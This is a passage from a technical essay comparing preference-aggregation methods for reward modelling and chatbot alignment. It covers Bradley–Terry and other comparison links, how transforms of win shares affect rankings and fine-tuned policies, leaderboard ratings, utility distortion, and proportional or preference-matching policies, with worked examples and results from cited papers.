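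In this example, when the three responses are equally common, the best reward has a total excess loss of about 0.038 with either embedding. This is entirely embedding loss when the embedding has one number and entirely agreement cost when it has two. More generally, if a richer embedding keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, g can ignore the additional features, so the lowest possible total can't rise. In the paper's experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and other data, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. That presumably reflects how well the scores were fitted, since the decomposition alone can't produce it.

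The loss of agreement comes from cycles, which no scores can fit, however rich the features. But unanimous preferences cannot form a cycle if each person's ranking is transitive, so with rich enough features some reward function always matches them all.

### Transform, reward class or choice of pairs

The six-response example lets us change one thing at a time and see whether the fit still ranks c above c′ against everyone's wishes.

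| what changes | fitted θ | c′ above c? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (Bradley–Terry loss) | (0.68, 0.15) | no |
| raw shares as the link, fitted by least squares | (0.15, 0.03) | no |
| majority labels, θ no longer than 1 | (0.92, 0.40) | no |
| majority labels, no limit on θ | grows without bound | yes |
| a free score for each response | none | yes |
| every feature difference rescaled to length 1 | (0.65, 1.54) | yes |

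Replacing log-odds with raw shares doesn't help, and no remedy of that kind can work in general, because the theorem of Ge and colleagues covers both losses. Majority labels work here only because they remove all disagreement from the data, which lets θ grow. Any limit on θ can bring the reversal back. When the majority ranking isn't feasible, majority labels can't guarantee Pareto optimality even without a limit on θ.

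The reversal is possible because the reward class is restricted. If each response could take any score, the Bradley–Terry and raw-share fits would both rank these six responses by average win rate, which puts c′ above c. Whether a restricted model reverses a unanimous preference depends on which pairs people compare and how far apart the responses' features are. Rescaling the feature differences removes the reversal in this dataset without changing the loss or adding features. It wouldn't work for every dataset, since the guarantee also requires uniform directions.

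I think broken unanimity comes mostly from the reward class and the choice of pairs, and very little from log-odds. The same isn't true of lost majorities, because average win rates can overrule a majority even when every response has its own score. If the "voters" are a few written principles, a developer can easily check for broken unanimity by counting the training pairs where every principle favors the same response but the reward model doesn't score it higher.

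## How much the choice of transform changes results on real data

The example of four responses was built to show the transforms disagreeing about the winner. A developer still needs to know how often real comparisons produce such disagreements and how much harm they do. The answer depends partly on how the developer uses the scores. Picking the best of several answers requires only the order of the scores, while fine-tuning also uses the gaps between them.

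### When every transform gives the same order

The choice of transform can't affect the order under strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if majorities prefer a to b and b to c, a majority at least as large as either prefers a to c. If no pair splits evenly and a beats b, then a's share against every third response c is at least as large as b's. If b beats c, the condition gives P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c). If c beats a, applying the condition to c, a and b gives P(c,b) ≥ P(c,a), which is the same inequality. Otherwise a beats c and c beats b, so P(a,c) is above one half and P(b,c) is below it.

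The rest of the proof takes two lines. If a beats b and Ψ is increasing, then

Ψ(P(a,b)) > Ψ(P(b,a)), and
Ψ(P(a,c)) ≥ Ψ(P(b,c)) for every other c.

Adding these up gives *a* the higher score. If people compare every pair equally often, a maximum likelihood fit with any strictly increasing link also never ranks *b* above *a*, because the version of Pareto efficiency that Noothigattu and colleagues proved applies to this pair.

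The proof works for one pair at a time, so we can check which pairs in the four-response example violate the condition. Response d loses to the other three and never does better than they do against a third response, so every transform puts it last. The three pairs among a, b and c all violate the condition, and they are the only pairs whose order differs between the rankings. Response a beats b and c, but its probability of beating d is only 0.52, compared with 0.99 for b and 0.90 for c. Response c beats b, but b does better against d.

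A violation of strong stochastic transitivity doesn't have to change the ranking. If we draw three majority shares uniformly between one half and one, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, two thirds of the resulting tables violate the condition. Averaging raw shares departs from the majority ranking in one sixth of the tables. Averaging log-odds departs from it in all of those tables and some others, about 27 per cent in total, so the two transforms give different rankings in about 11 per cent. Real shares won't follow this distribution, but the calculation suggests that data can often violate the condition without the choice of transform mattering much.

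There is little evidence from real data. When the condition holds, the majority verdicts always fit a single ranking, so the web search dataset that Akash and colleagues mention, which has no Condorcet winner, must violate it. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, the Borda and Copeland winners differed in nearly half of the preference matrices, and those matrices must violate the condition too. Neither source is about chatbot answers.

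For chatbot answers, the usual data can't settle the question. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward dataset with N answers often has only N/2 comparisons, so each answer appears once. Such data can't contain a cycle, whatever people's preferences are. Leaderboards have far more votes per item. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models and 1.7 million votes for Chatbot Arena, which is more than 26,000 votes per model. Spread evenly, this would be about 200 votes per pair, enough to estimate each share to within about 7 percentage points. Large violations would be detectable, but not which side of a 52 to 48 split has the majority. A model's average win rate would be accurate to within about 0.6 points.

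### Telling the links apart by fit

Even if the comparisons come from differences of scores, the transform can matter as a link, because it determines which shares the scores predict. In *Are All Linear Paired Comparison Models Empirically Equivalent?* (1992), Hal Stern studied a family of models based on score differences and built from gamma-distributed random variables. The family includes both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model. He fitted the models to several sets of sports results, and the fits were almost identical. He concluded that the models are practically equivalent with samples of the usual size.

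If a is preferred to b in 75 per cent of judgements, and b to c in 75 per cent, the logit and probit predictions for a over c differ by only 1.1 percentage points. Even if we knew the first two shares exactly, we would need about 5,000 judgements of a against c for an 80 per cent chance of telling the two predictions apart. Few datasets have that many judgements of one pair, so a developer will rarely be able to choose a link by its fit. But links that fit equally well can still lead to different policies, because they differ most on lopsided pairs.

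### Training for order alone

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only *order consistency*, meaning that it ranks answers in the same order as the true reward. Any strictly increasing function of the true reward has the same best answer. On this view, the Bradley–Terry loss solves a harder problem than necessary, because it is also used to estimate the comparison probabilities.

Their alternative ignores the pairing. It labels each answer 1 if it won its comparison and 0 if it lost, then trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and the answer. The classifier's log-odds are the reward. With balanced data and unrestricted scores, the classifier learns each answer's average win rate, so the reward is the log-odds of that average. Log-odds increase with the win rate, so applying them after averaging doesn't change the order. A Bradley–Terry fit to the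 same data also ranks by average win rate, so under these conditions both methods give the same ranking, which is c, b, a, d in the four-response example. Any difference in practice must come from noise, uneven comparisons or the limits of the model.

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry training with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with simulated mistakes that were more common when two answers had similar true scores. Each trained model then selected the best of 500 answers, and the existing reward model graded the selection. With 40,000 labels and error rates from 5 to 38 per cent, the classifiers generally selected better answers, but Bradley–Terry training did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

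In the runs that varied the error rate, the simulated labellers preferred the better answer with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in true scores and β is the labeller's accuracy. The Bradley–Terry model was therefore exactly right, yet it often did worse than the classifiers, so the correct link doesn't guarantee the best ranking from a limited sample. These runs didn't isolate the effect of the link, though, because the classifiers also ignored which answers were paired, and some of them used decision trees instead of a neural network. The test also couldn't detect badly spaced scores, because choosing the best of 500 answers depends only on their order.

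The paper's theorem supports order consistency less strongly than the experiments do. If the model agrees with a fraction 1 − δε of the labels, the theorem guarantees the correct order for at least a fraction 1 − 4ε − δ − κ of pairs, where κ allows for pairs that labellers often get wrong. Even with 99 per cent agreement and κ = 0, the guarantee covers at most 60 per cent of pairs, whatever the values of δ and ε. When a tenth or more of the labels are wrong, a model can't reach 99 per cent agreement on new data, so the theorem guarantees little in the noisy conditions where the classifiers did best.

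The choice of which answers to compare also had a large effect. Labellers normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues got better reward models by pairing answers to different prompts, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. Such pairs differ more in true score on average, so the simulated labellers made fewer mistakes. Comparing answers to unrelated prompts, such as a poem and a tax calculation, might be harder for human labellers than for a reward model.

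A more recent method, from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), gives each answer a probability distribution over a fixed list of ratings. P(a,b) is the chance that a rating drawn for a is higher than one drawn for b. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which the ratings are continuous and the noise is double exponential with a fixed spread. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2 per cent on four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 68.6 per cent for a Bradley–Terry model with 27 billion, though the Bradley–Terry model led on one of them, PPE-P, by 68.3 to 63.9. The two also differ in size and base model, so we can't tell from these scores how much the change in comparison model contributed. A clean test would change only the loss and keep the data, base model and training budget fixed.

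### Shares near 0 and 1

Fitted scores also predict the result for pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose people have compared both a and b with c, but not with each other. If F is the inverse of Ψ, the predicted share is

P(a,b) = F(Ψ(P(a,c)) + Ψ(P(c,b))).

In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) examine how much this prediction changes when one of the known shares changes slightly. In their example, P(c,b) is 0.02 and P(a,c) is 0.99, but training shifts the fitted value of P(a,c) up or down by about one percentage point. The table adds two other links to their example.

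| link | P(a,c) = 0.9801 | P(a,c) = 0.99 | P(a,c) = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log-odds | 0.501 | 0.669 | 0.995 |
| probit | 0.501 | 0.607 | 0.952 |
| raw shares | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.520 |

Xu and Kankanhalli print about 0.96 for the last log-odds entry, but their formula gives 0.995. When P(a,c) is 0.99, a small change in P(a,c) moves the log-odds prediction by about 22 times as much, the probit prediction by about 14 times as much, and the raw-share prediction by the same amount.

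This sensitivity provably has no limit for any smooth, increasing and symmetric link whose scores use the whole real line, so replacing the logit with the probit can't remove the problem. The result doesn't apply to raw shares because their score differences are bounded. But a raw-share link can predict shares above 1, as it does for A over C when A is preferred to B, and B to C, 80 per cent of the time.

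In this example, all three links rank a above b exactly when P(a,c) exceeds 0.98. The choice of link changes only the size of the gap between the scores of a and b.

The prediction is highly sensitive only when shares are extreme. Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the logit implies that the prediction changes more than twice as fast as the known share in about 7 per cent of all combinations of the two shares, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3 per cent. This would matter little if shares were spread evenly, so they measured how often extreme shares occur in practice by running two public reward models on 8,552 pairs of answers from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A model with 70 billion parameters predicted a share below 10 per cent or at least 90 per cent for 57 per cent of the pairs, while a much smaller model did so for 18 per cent.

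These are predictions, not counts of people, and the larger model's predictions were overconfident on these data. It gave the human-preferred answer less than a 5 per cent chance in 1,184 pairs and at least a 90 per cent chance in 3,369. If its probabilities had been accurate, fewer than 180 pairs would have fallen in the first group. Its score gaps are much too wide for these labels, perhaps because its original labellers applied different standards. A test of ranking accuracy alone wouldn't reveal that the gaps are too wide.

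Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the sensitivity in chatbots trained by direct preference optimisation. They generated answers to questions about which of two animals the model prefers, choosing from dogs, cats and birds. In the data, the first animal beat the second 99 per cent of the time, the second beat the third at a rate they varied from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five, and no example compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times on each dataset and asked each trained model 200 times for its preference. Small changes in the data could move a learned preference from near 0 to near 1. When they lowered the 99 per cent to 50, preferences changed more gradually. Some jumps occurred where the formula didn't predict them, which they attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training. Every run used the logit, so we can't tell whether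 another link would have done better.

### From score gaps to a policy

The argument that only order matters fails for the usual kind of fine-tuning. With a reward r in place of the average transformed share, the earlier formula for the best policy gives

π(y)/π(y′) = (π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) · exp((r(y) − r(y′))/τ).

Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, and doubling every reward is the same as halving τ. Any other increasing transform of the rewards preserves their order but changes the policy.

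Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use this freedom to choose a transform. They take an already trained Bradley–Terry reward and call an answer good if people would prefer it to some reference answer to the same prompt. Let q(y) be the probability of that. They want a policy proportional to π_ref(y) · q(y)^(1/τ), which for τ = 1 is the distribution of the reference model's answers given that they are good. Comparing this with the formula above shows that the reward has to be log q(y). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this equals

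log σ(r(y) − r(reference answer)).

Subtracting the reference answer's reward is essential when the transform is curved. Training on pairs that share a prompt determines each prompt's rewards only up to an arbitrary constant, and that constant would affect the results of a curved transform.

In terms of comparison probabilities, this transform is Ψ(p) = log p with a single fixed opponent. Suppose one answer beats the reference answer 99 per cent of the time and another beats it 99.9 per cent of the time. With τ = 1, training on log-odds multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by about ten, while training on log p raises that ratio by only about 1 per cent. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward can reliably tell two such answers apart.

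Part of that difference comes from scale, so the following table rescales every transform to the same slope at an even split. Each entry is the factor by which training changes the relative probability of two answers whose shares against the reference answer differ as shown.

| transform | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.99 to 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log-odds | 10.1 | 1.50 | 10.1 |
| probit | 3.4 | 1.50 | 3.4 |
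| log p | 100 | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| raw shares | 1.04 | 1.49 | 1.04 |

Near an even split, the choice of transform makes almost no difference. At the extremes, even the logit and the probit differ by a factor of three, though Stern found that such models fit ordinary data almost equally well. A developer who picks one of them for convenience is therefore also choosing how strongly training rewards the last percentage point of preference. Raw shares, which identity preference optimisation uses, reward gains weakly at both extremes. The transform log p rewards them weakly only when p is high, so training concentrates on answers that are clearly worse than the reference.

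Wang and colleagues tested log p on public data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model for each, then fine-tuned a small version of PaLM 2 for 20,000 steps at several penalty weights. For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they set the reference reward for each prompt at the estimated 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's answers. They evaluated the policies with a prompted PaLM 2 model and a larger reward model, neither of which had provided the training reward. At the same distance from the starting model, policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates.

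Of the experiments described here, this is the closest to changing only the transform. Both versions used the same learned rewards and ranked the answers to each prompt in the same order, differing only in the gaps between scores, so choosing the best of 500 answers would have given identical results. However, the larger reward model learned from the same preference data as the small ones, so it may share some of their errors. Log p might also help less when the original reward is more accurate.

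The choice of transform can also change the order of answers when a developer adds several rewards together. Suppose one answer beats the reference answers 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats them 45 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 99 per cent on harmlessness. Their summed log-odds are equal, but with log p the first answer becomes about 1.8 times as probable relative to the second. If the 99 per cent were 99.9, log-odds would favour the second answer, for the same reason that b's victory over d makes it the log-odds winner among the four responses. The sum of the log p values is the log of the probability that an answer is good in both respects, if the two judgements are independent given the prompt and the answer. In experiments with both qualities, Wang and colleagues report that policies trained on the transformed sum did better than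 those trained on the plain sum at every distance from the starting model, and that the plain-sum policies got worse when they moved far from it.

### Leaderboards

A leaderboard mainly needs an order, so the spacing of its scores matters less than in fine-tuning. Many leaderboards use Bradley–Terry ratings or Elo, the chess rating system, which has the same formula on a different scale and can update after every game. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, propose ratings that aim at the Kemeny ranking. Their loss is the same as the soft Kemeny loss of An and colleagues, which for each judgement that a is better than b adds

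σ((r(b) − r(a))/τ).

Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner always gets the highest rating, which Elo doesn't guarantee. We can see why from the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a), which is

−(1/τ) · Σ_b (votes for a over b − votes for b over a) · σ′((r(a) − r(b))/τ).

If a is the Condorcet winner, every term in the sum is positive, so raising r(a) always lowers the loss. Its rating therefore rises to the maximum the method allows, however large the other majorities are. Other responses may reach the maximum too. In the four-response example, a, b and c all tie at the top if the allowed range of ratings is no wider than τ, so a developer has to make the range wide enough to separate them.

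Lanctot and colleagues measure the distance between two rankings as the fraction of pairs that the two order differently. On 865 sets of votes from PrefLib, a public archive, their rankings were on average between 0 and 0.043 away from the Kemeny ranking. With ten alternatives, a distance of 0.043 is about two reversed pairs out of 45. In the four-response example, a Bradley–Terry fit reverses two pairs out of six, a distance of 0.33.

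Two rankings can be a small distance apart and still have different winners. In one of their examples, with five voters, the Kemeny ranking is C, A, B, which contradicts 5 of the 15 pairwise judgements, while A, C, B contradicts 6. C is the Condorcet winner, but A and C have equal average win rates, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives them the same score. The distance counts a swap at the top the same as a swap at the bottom, so anyone who cares mostly about first place should check the winner directly.

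They also tested their method on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, with 52,958 human players who each appeared in only about four games on average. On held-out games, their rankings disagreed with the results less than those from Elo or several voting methods. This comparison somewhat favours their method, because the test counts the kind of disagreement that the method is trained to minimise, while Elo is trained to predict probabilities. In a simulated tournament with noisy results, their method came closest to the true ranking when at least 59 per cent of the data were missing.

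A leaderboard that switches from Elo to the ratings of Lanctot and colleagues no longer predicts win probabilities. An Elo lead of 100 points corresponds to a predicted win rate of 64 per cent, which anyone can check against new votes. The ratings of Lanctot and colleagues only rank the models, so a 100-point lead does not predict how often users will prefer one model to the other.

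## Whether scores should serve welfare, majorities or proportional shares

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer response *a* to response *b*, and a chatbot has to treat them all alike. A majoritarian would have it always give *a*, while someone who wants proportional shares would have it give *a* 60 per cent of the time. Someone who wants the highest average utility needs to know how much each person gains, because 40 people who care a lot can outweigh 60 who care little. Most of the axioms matter more for one of these goals than for the others, so people who disagree about axioms often disagree about the goal.

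### Two populations with the same shares

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study average utility with a model of how individuals choose. Each person has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response and picks a over b with probability

σ(β(u(a) − u(b))).

Here β measures how closely choices follow utility, and it is the same for everyone. Each person therefore follows a Bradley–Terry model, but people's utilities can differ in any way. If β is log 99, or about 4.6, a person with utility 1 for one response and 0 for another picks the first 99 per cent of the time.

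In each of the following populations of a hundred people, ten care a lot and ninety care very little.

| | ten people | ninety people | P(a,b) | average utility of a | average utility of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| population 1 | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 0.048 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.043 |
| population 2 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 0.048, b = 0 | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.100 |

In population 1, the ten almost always pick a, while the ninety pick b 55 per cent of the time, so the votes split evenly. Population 2 has the same split with a and b swapped. On average, a is more than twice as good as b in population 1 and less than half as good in population 2. It is the favourite of 10 per cent of people in population 1 and 90 per cent in population 2. No transform can distinguish the two populations, because its input is 0.50 in both.

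Asking each person more questions can help tell the two populations apart, but collecting more single judgements doesn't. If people answer the same question three times, independently, 17.7 per cent of population 1 choose a every time and 15.3 per cent choose b every time. In population 2 these figures are reversed. Asking twice isn't enough, because with an even split "a twice" and "b twice" are always equally common. Even with three answers, we can infer strength of preference from consistency only if β is the same for everyone, because a careful labeller with mild preferences looks the same as a careless one with strong preferences.

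Groups can stay hidden even if nobody makes a mistake, because different sets of ballots can produce the same pairwise shares. In the first electorate for the four-response example, 52 people rank a first, 40 rank b first and 8 rank c first. The following electorate has the same shares but very different first choices.

| voters | ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 47 | c, b, d, a |
| 30 | a, b, c, d |
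| 12 | a, c, b, d |
| 10 | a, b, d, c |
| 1 | c, d, b, a |

Now 48 people rank c first and nobody ranks b first, so the shares can't show whether 40 people rank b first or none do.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Because the shares don't determine average utility, Gölz and colleagues ask how bad a method's choice can be. They measure this by distortion, which was quoted earlier for the Copeland rule. Here it is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method returns, in the worst case over all populations and with an unlimited number of comparisons.

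Gölz and colleagues set a maximum Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model instead of using the usual penalty. They compare the method's policy with the best policy within the same limit, so the method isn't marked down for missing good answers that the limit rules out.

Write D for (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is about 2.34 when β is log 99. Their main results are as follows.

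| method | no limit on the policy | policy limited by a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| reward model or direct preference optimisation | at most D²; at least about β when β is large | can grow exponentially in β |
| game with raw shares as payoffs | D | D |
| any method, with one comparison per person | at least D | at least D |

The last row comes from a larger version of population 1. A small minority has utility 1 for one special response and 0 for the rest, while everyone else has a tiny utility for every response except that one. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every pair splits evenly. The data then don't show which response is special, and when there are many responses, a guess is almost always wrong.

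The game achieves D for a reason that takes only a few lines. Let L = 1/4, the slope of σ at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, the slope of the straight line from the middle of the curve to its value at β. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(Lu − ℓv).

If u is larger, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, and ℓ is no larger than L. If v is larger, the curve lies below the straight line. Averaging over people turns the right side into average utilities. The game's solution wins at least half of its comparisons against any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. L times the solution's average utility is therefore at least ℓ times that highest average, so the ratio of the highest average to the solution's is at most L/ℓ, which equals D.

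The same argument covers any method that picks a Condorcet winner when one exists, as long as no limit on the policy interferes, because a Condorcet winner also wins at least half of its comparisons against the best response. So in that case, log-odds or majority verdicts work as well as raw shares as payoffs, and majority rule loses at most a factor of D in average utility. When majority preferences form a cycle, the argument needs an average of raw shares. The bound reported earlier for the Copeland rule, which also covers cycles, is exactly twice D.

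Gölz and colleagues have to apply the inequality twice for average win rates, once for the Borda winner and once for the best response, which gives a bound of D², or about 5.5 when β is log 99. The true worst case lies between D and D².

All of these guarantees get weaker as people choose more consistently. When β is very large, people always pick the response they like better, however small the difference, so their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it. Gölz and colleagues point out that in the older theory of distortion, which assumes such choices, the Borda rule and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion. The bounds here are finite because people sometimes pick the response they like less, and do so more often when they care less about the difference.

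### How a reference model can make things worse

Reward-based training does much worse under a limit because the scores may depend mostly on comparisons with a response that the policy can't use. Here is a small version of the construction in Gölz and colleagues, again with β equal to log 99. Responses a, b and c have utilities of 0.22, 0 and 1 for 95 per cent of people, and 0, 1 and 0 for the other 5 per cent. The average utility is then 0.21 for a and 0.05 for b, and about 70 per cent of judgements favour a over b.

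Suppose c appears in the comparison data 99 times as often as a or b. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on their comparisons with c. Response b wins 5.9 per cent of these, mostly thanks to the minority who love it, and a wins 5.0 per cent, so a Bradley–Terry fit scores b higher. This wouldn't matter if the chatbot could give c, which has the highest score and an average utility of 0.95. But if the reference model almost never produces c, training within the limit can only shift between a and b, and it shifts towards b, which has about a quarter of a's utility. The ratio of a's utility to b's can grow exponentially with β. A game inside the same limit compares a and b directly and favours a.

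The construction needs comparison data that differ greatly from the reference model's outputs. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward-based training can be when the two match, which is closer to what happens when the labelled answers are sampled from the model itself.

They also prove that if the two members of a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of reward-based training is unbounded. They consider this worrying for Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the top model could be far less useful to the average visitor than one ranked below it. The theorem shows that some patterns of comparisons lead to this result, but it doesn't show that Arena's does.

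### What majority rule gives and takes away

When there is a Condorcet winner, majority rule picks a response that no majority would vote to replace. When there are only two responses and everyone has equally strong preferences, it also maximises average utility.

The cost falls entirely on the losing side. With a 51 to 49 split, the 49 per cent never get the answer they prefer. If the chatbot gave the two answers in proportion instead, a random person would get their preferred answer 0.51² + 0.49², or 50.02 per cent, of the time, compared with 51 per cent under majority rule. The majority's gain in this average is about one percentage point, and the minority goes from getting its way 49 per cent of the time to never. In general, if a fraction p is in the majority, majority rule raises the average by

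(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Choosing options in proportion to their support, rather than always choosing the majority's option, lowers the average share of people who get what they prefer by at most 12.5 percentage points, at a split of 75 to 25. The loss is small when opinion is close, which is also when majority rule leaves out the most people.

How unfair this is depends on whether the same people lose each time. Most people do fairly well over time if they are in the minority on some prompts and in the majority on others. But if the same 49 per cent lose on every political or religious question, they may reasonably feel that the chatbot was built for somebody else.

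*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* points out that reward-based training and the game are also unstable when majorities are narrow. When preferences between two responses are almost evenly split, a tiny change in the shares can switch either method from always giving one response to always giving the other.

### Preference matching

The proposal for proportional shares that stays closest to the Bradley–Terry model is *preference matching*. If the model holds with scores r, the target policy is

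π\*(y) = e^r(y) / (sum of e^r(y′) over all responses y′).

The ratio of two responses' probabilities then equals their odds in the comparison data. If 75 per cent prefer a to b and 75 per cent prefer b to c, the policy gives a, b and c in the ratio 9:3:1, or about 69, 23 and 8 per cent of the time. This applies Luce's rule for choosing from a full set of options to the chatbot's responses.

Training that only maximises the score produces response a every time. Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse, a term they take from a 2024 paper by Jiancong Xiao and others, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The usual penalty prevents the collapse but gives π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ), which matches the target only if the reference model gives all responses equal probability and τ is 1. According to Shi and colleagues, the 2024 paper reaches the target by modifying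 the penalty.

It is easy to see what a suitable penalty looks like. Replace the divergence from the reference model with the average of log π(y), so that the policy maximises

Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − log π(y)].

This equals a constant minus KL(π ‖ π\*), so the optimum is exactly π\*. The new term rewards a policy for spreading its probability. The reference model no longer appears in the objective.

Xiao and colleagues' later claim that RLHF already satisfies preference matching does not contradict this, because by RLHF they mainly mean fitting the reward model. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the fitted scores contain the right ratios, and the later search for the highest score loses them. They add a third requirement, *group preference matching*, for fairness between subgroups when no Bradley–Terry model fits, and find that RLHF does not meet it.

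Without a reference model, matching can give a good answer very little probability when there are many bad ones. Suppose one good answer has a score of 5 and 10,000 bad ones have a score of 0. More than 99 per cent of people prefer the good answer to any given bad one, but matching gives it only 1.5 per cent of the probability. A chatbot can produce far more than 10,000 bad answers, so somebody has to restrict the list before matching makes sense.

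Matching also treats every vote as a view worth representing. If a tenth of labellers choose a wrong answer by mistake, a matching policy gives that answer a tenth of the time. The case for matching is much stronger when the shares reflect disagreement about values or taste.

### Why no smooth payoff achieves matching

Under the Bradley–Terry model, there is a Condorcet winner if no two scores are equal. Every payoff that satisfies the Condorcet condition gives that response all the probability, so the game cannot achieve preference matching with such a payoff. Shi and colleagues prove that no other smooth payoff achieves it either.

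In the game, players choose among n responses with positive target probabilities π₁, …, πₙ. A player who chooses response i against response j receives f(πᵢ/πⱼ), or a constant C if both choose the same response. The function f is smooth, and neither f nor C depends on the target or on n. This covers every smooth transform Ψ, because under Bradley–Terry the ratio πᵢ/πⱼ is the odds of i over j. The theorem is that no such f and C make the target the game's only solution for every possible target.

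The proof first shows that the target must earn the same amount t against every response:

Cπⱼ + (sum of πᵢ f(πᵢ/πⱼ) over i ≠ j) = t for every j.

If the target lottery had a higher payoff against some response than against others, the opponent would avoid that response. That would leave too few equations to determine the target uniquely, so nearby lotteries would also be solutions.

These equations have to hold for every target. Shi and colleagues therefore move a little probability from one response to another, keep the rest fixed, and compare how the equations for two other responses change. The comparison forces f(x) + x f′(x) to be constant, so that

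f(x) = A/x + B

for some constants A and B. Putting this back into the equation, the target earns

B + (C + (n − 1)A − B)πⱼ

against response j. This is the same for every j only if B = C + (n − 1)A. Since none of the constants may depend on n, A has to be zero. But then every payoff equals C, every lottery is a solution, and the target is no longer the only one.

The last step shows that the assumption to drop is that the payoffs don't depend on n. Without it, one can set A = −1, B = 0 and C = n − 1. A player then gains n − 1 for choosing the same response as the opponent, and otherwise loses an amount equal to the odds of the opponent's response over their own. With two responses and a target of 60 to 40, the payoff is 1 when the choices agree, −0.67 for a against b, and −1.5 for b against a. A player who chooses a 60 per cent of the time and b 40 per cent of the time averages exactly 0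 against either response.

That fix doesn't help much with a chatbot, because n is the number of answers it could give, which is enormous and unknown. For a short list with known scores, a developer can calculate e^r directly and doesn't need a game. Shi and colleagues also give a payoff that uses the target probabilities instead of their ratios, but anyone who knows those probabilities has already solved the problem. They leave open whether a continuous payoff that isn't smooth could work.

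The theorem also doesn't cover games with a penalty, and these can produce matching. Suppose the payoffs are log-odds, and subtract from each player's payoff the average of log π(y) under that player's own policy π. Under Bradley–Terry, the best policy is then proportional to e^r, again regardless of what the opponent chooses. The penalty produces the matching, as it does in reward-based training.

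### Proportional shares without a Bradley–Terry model

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* drops the Bradley–Terry model and defines proportionality by people's first choices alone. Let w(a) be the share of people who rank option a first. *Population-proportional alignment* requires a method to give option a a probability of at least α · w(a), for some α above zero that may depend on the population.

*Population-bounded manipulability* limits what a group can gain by lying. If the people who rank alternative *a* first make up a share w of the population, they must not be able to use false rankings to raise *a*'s probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. So a group can be certain of getting its favourite only if it includes everybody.

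Average win rates and maximal lotteries fail both axioms for every α and γ. They fail even with two responses, because a group of 51 per cent gets everything and the other 49 per cent get nothing. Random dictatorship, which returns the favourite of a randomly chosen person, satisfies both axioms in their strongest form. But it requires people's first choices, and the two electorates for the four responses show that the shares don't determine them.

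The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* therefore works out which first-choice shares are compatible with the data and builds a policy close to them. A simplified version gives each response a probability proportional to its *ceiling*, which is its lowest share against any opponent. Anyone who ranks a first prefers it to every rival, so w(a) can't exceed a's ceiling.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
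| ceiling | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| probability | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| first choices, first electorate | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |
| first choices, second electorate | 0.52 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |

The ceilings add up to 1.41, so every response gets at least 1/1.41, or 71 per cent, of its proportional share in any electorate with these comparison shares. No method that uses only the comparison shares can guarantee more here, because each response's proportional share reaches its ceiling in some such electorate.

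This rule also limits manipulation. Whatever the group behind a does, the ceilings of the other responses add up to at least 1 − w, the share of everyone else. Response a can therefore get at most 1/(2 − w), which is never more than (1 + w)/2. The rule is Pareto optimal in a strong sense, since any response that everyone ranks below some other response has a ceiling of zero. It is also monotonic, because moving a up in someone's ranking can't lower a's ceiling or raise any other response's ceiling.

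The guarantee against manipulation is loose, though, because it allows the favourite of a 10 per cent group a probability of up to 53 per cent. A small group's favourite can get a high probability even when nobody lies. In the first electorate, only eight people rank response c first, but it gets a third of the probability because the data are consistent with 48 people doing so.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* also offers a softmax version that gives up some proportionality to choose the Condorcet winner more often. Ceilings make such a compromise easy, because a Condorcet winner's ceiling is above one half and every other ceiling is below it. If the ceilings are raised to the twentieth power and then divided by their sum, option a gets 83 per cent of the probability. The paper reports that its own method works and scales in tests on recommendation tasks and language models. Neither those tests nor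 more pairwise comparisons can remove the ambiguity about first choices.

### Different answers for different groups

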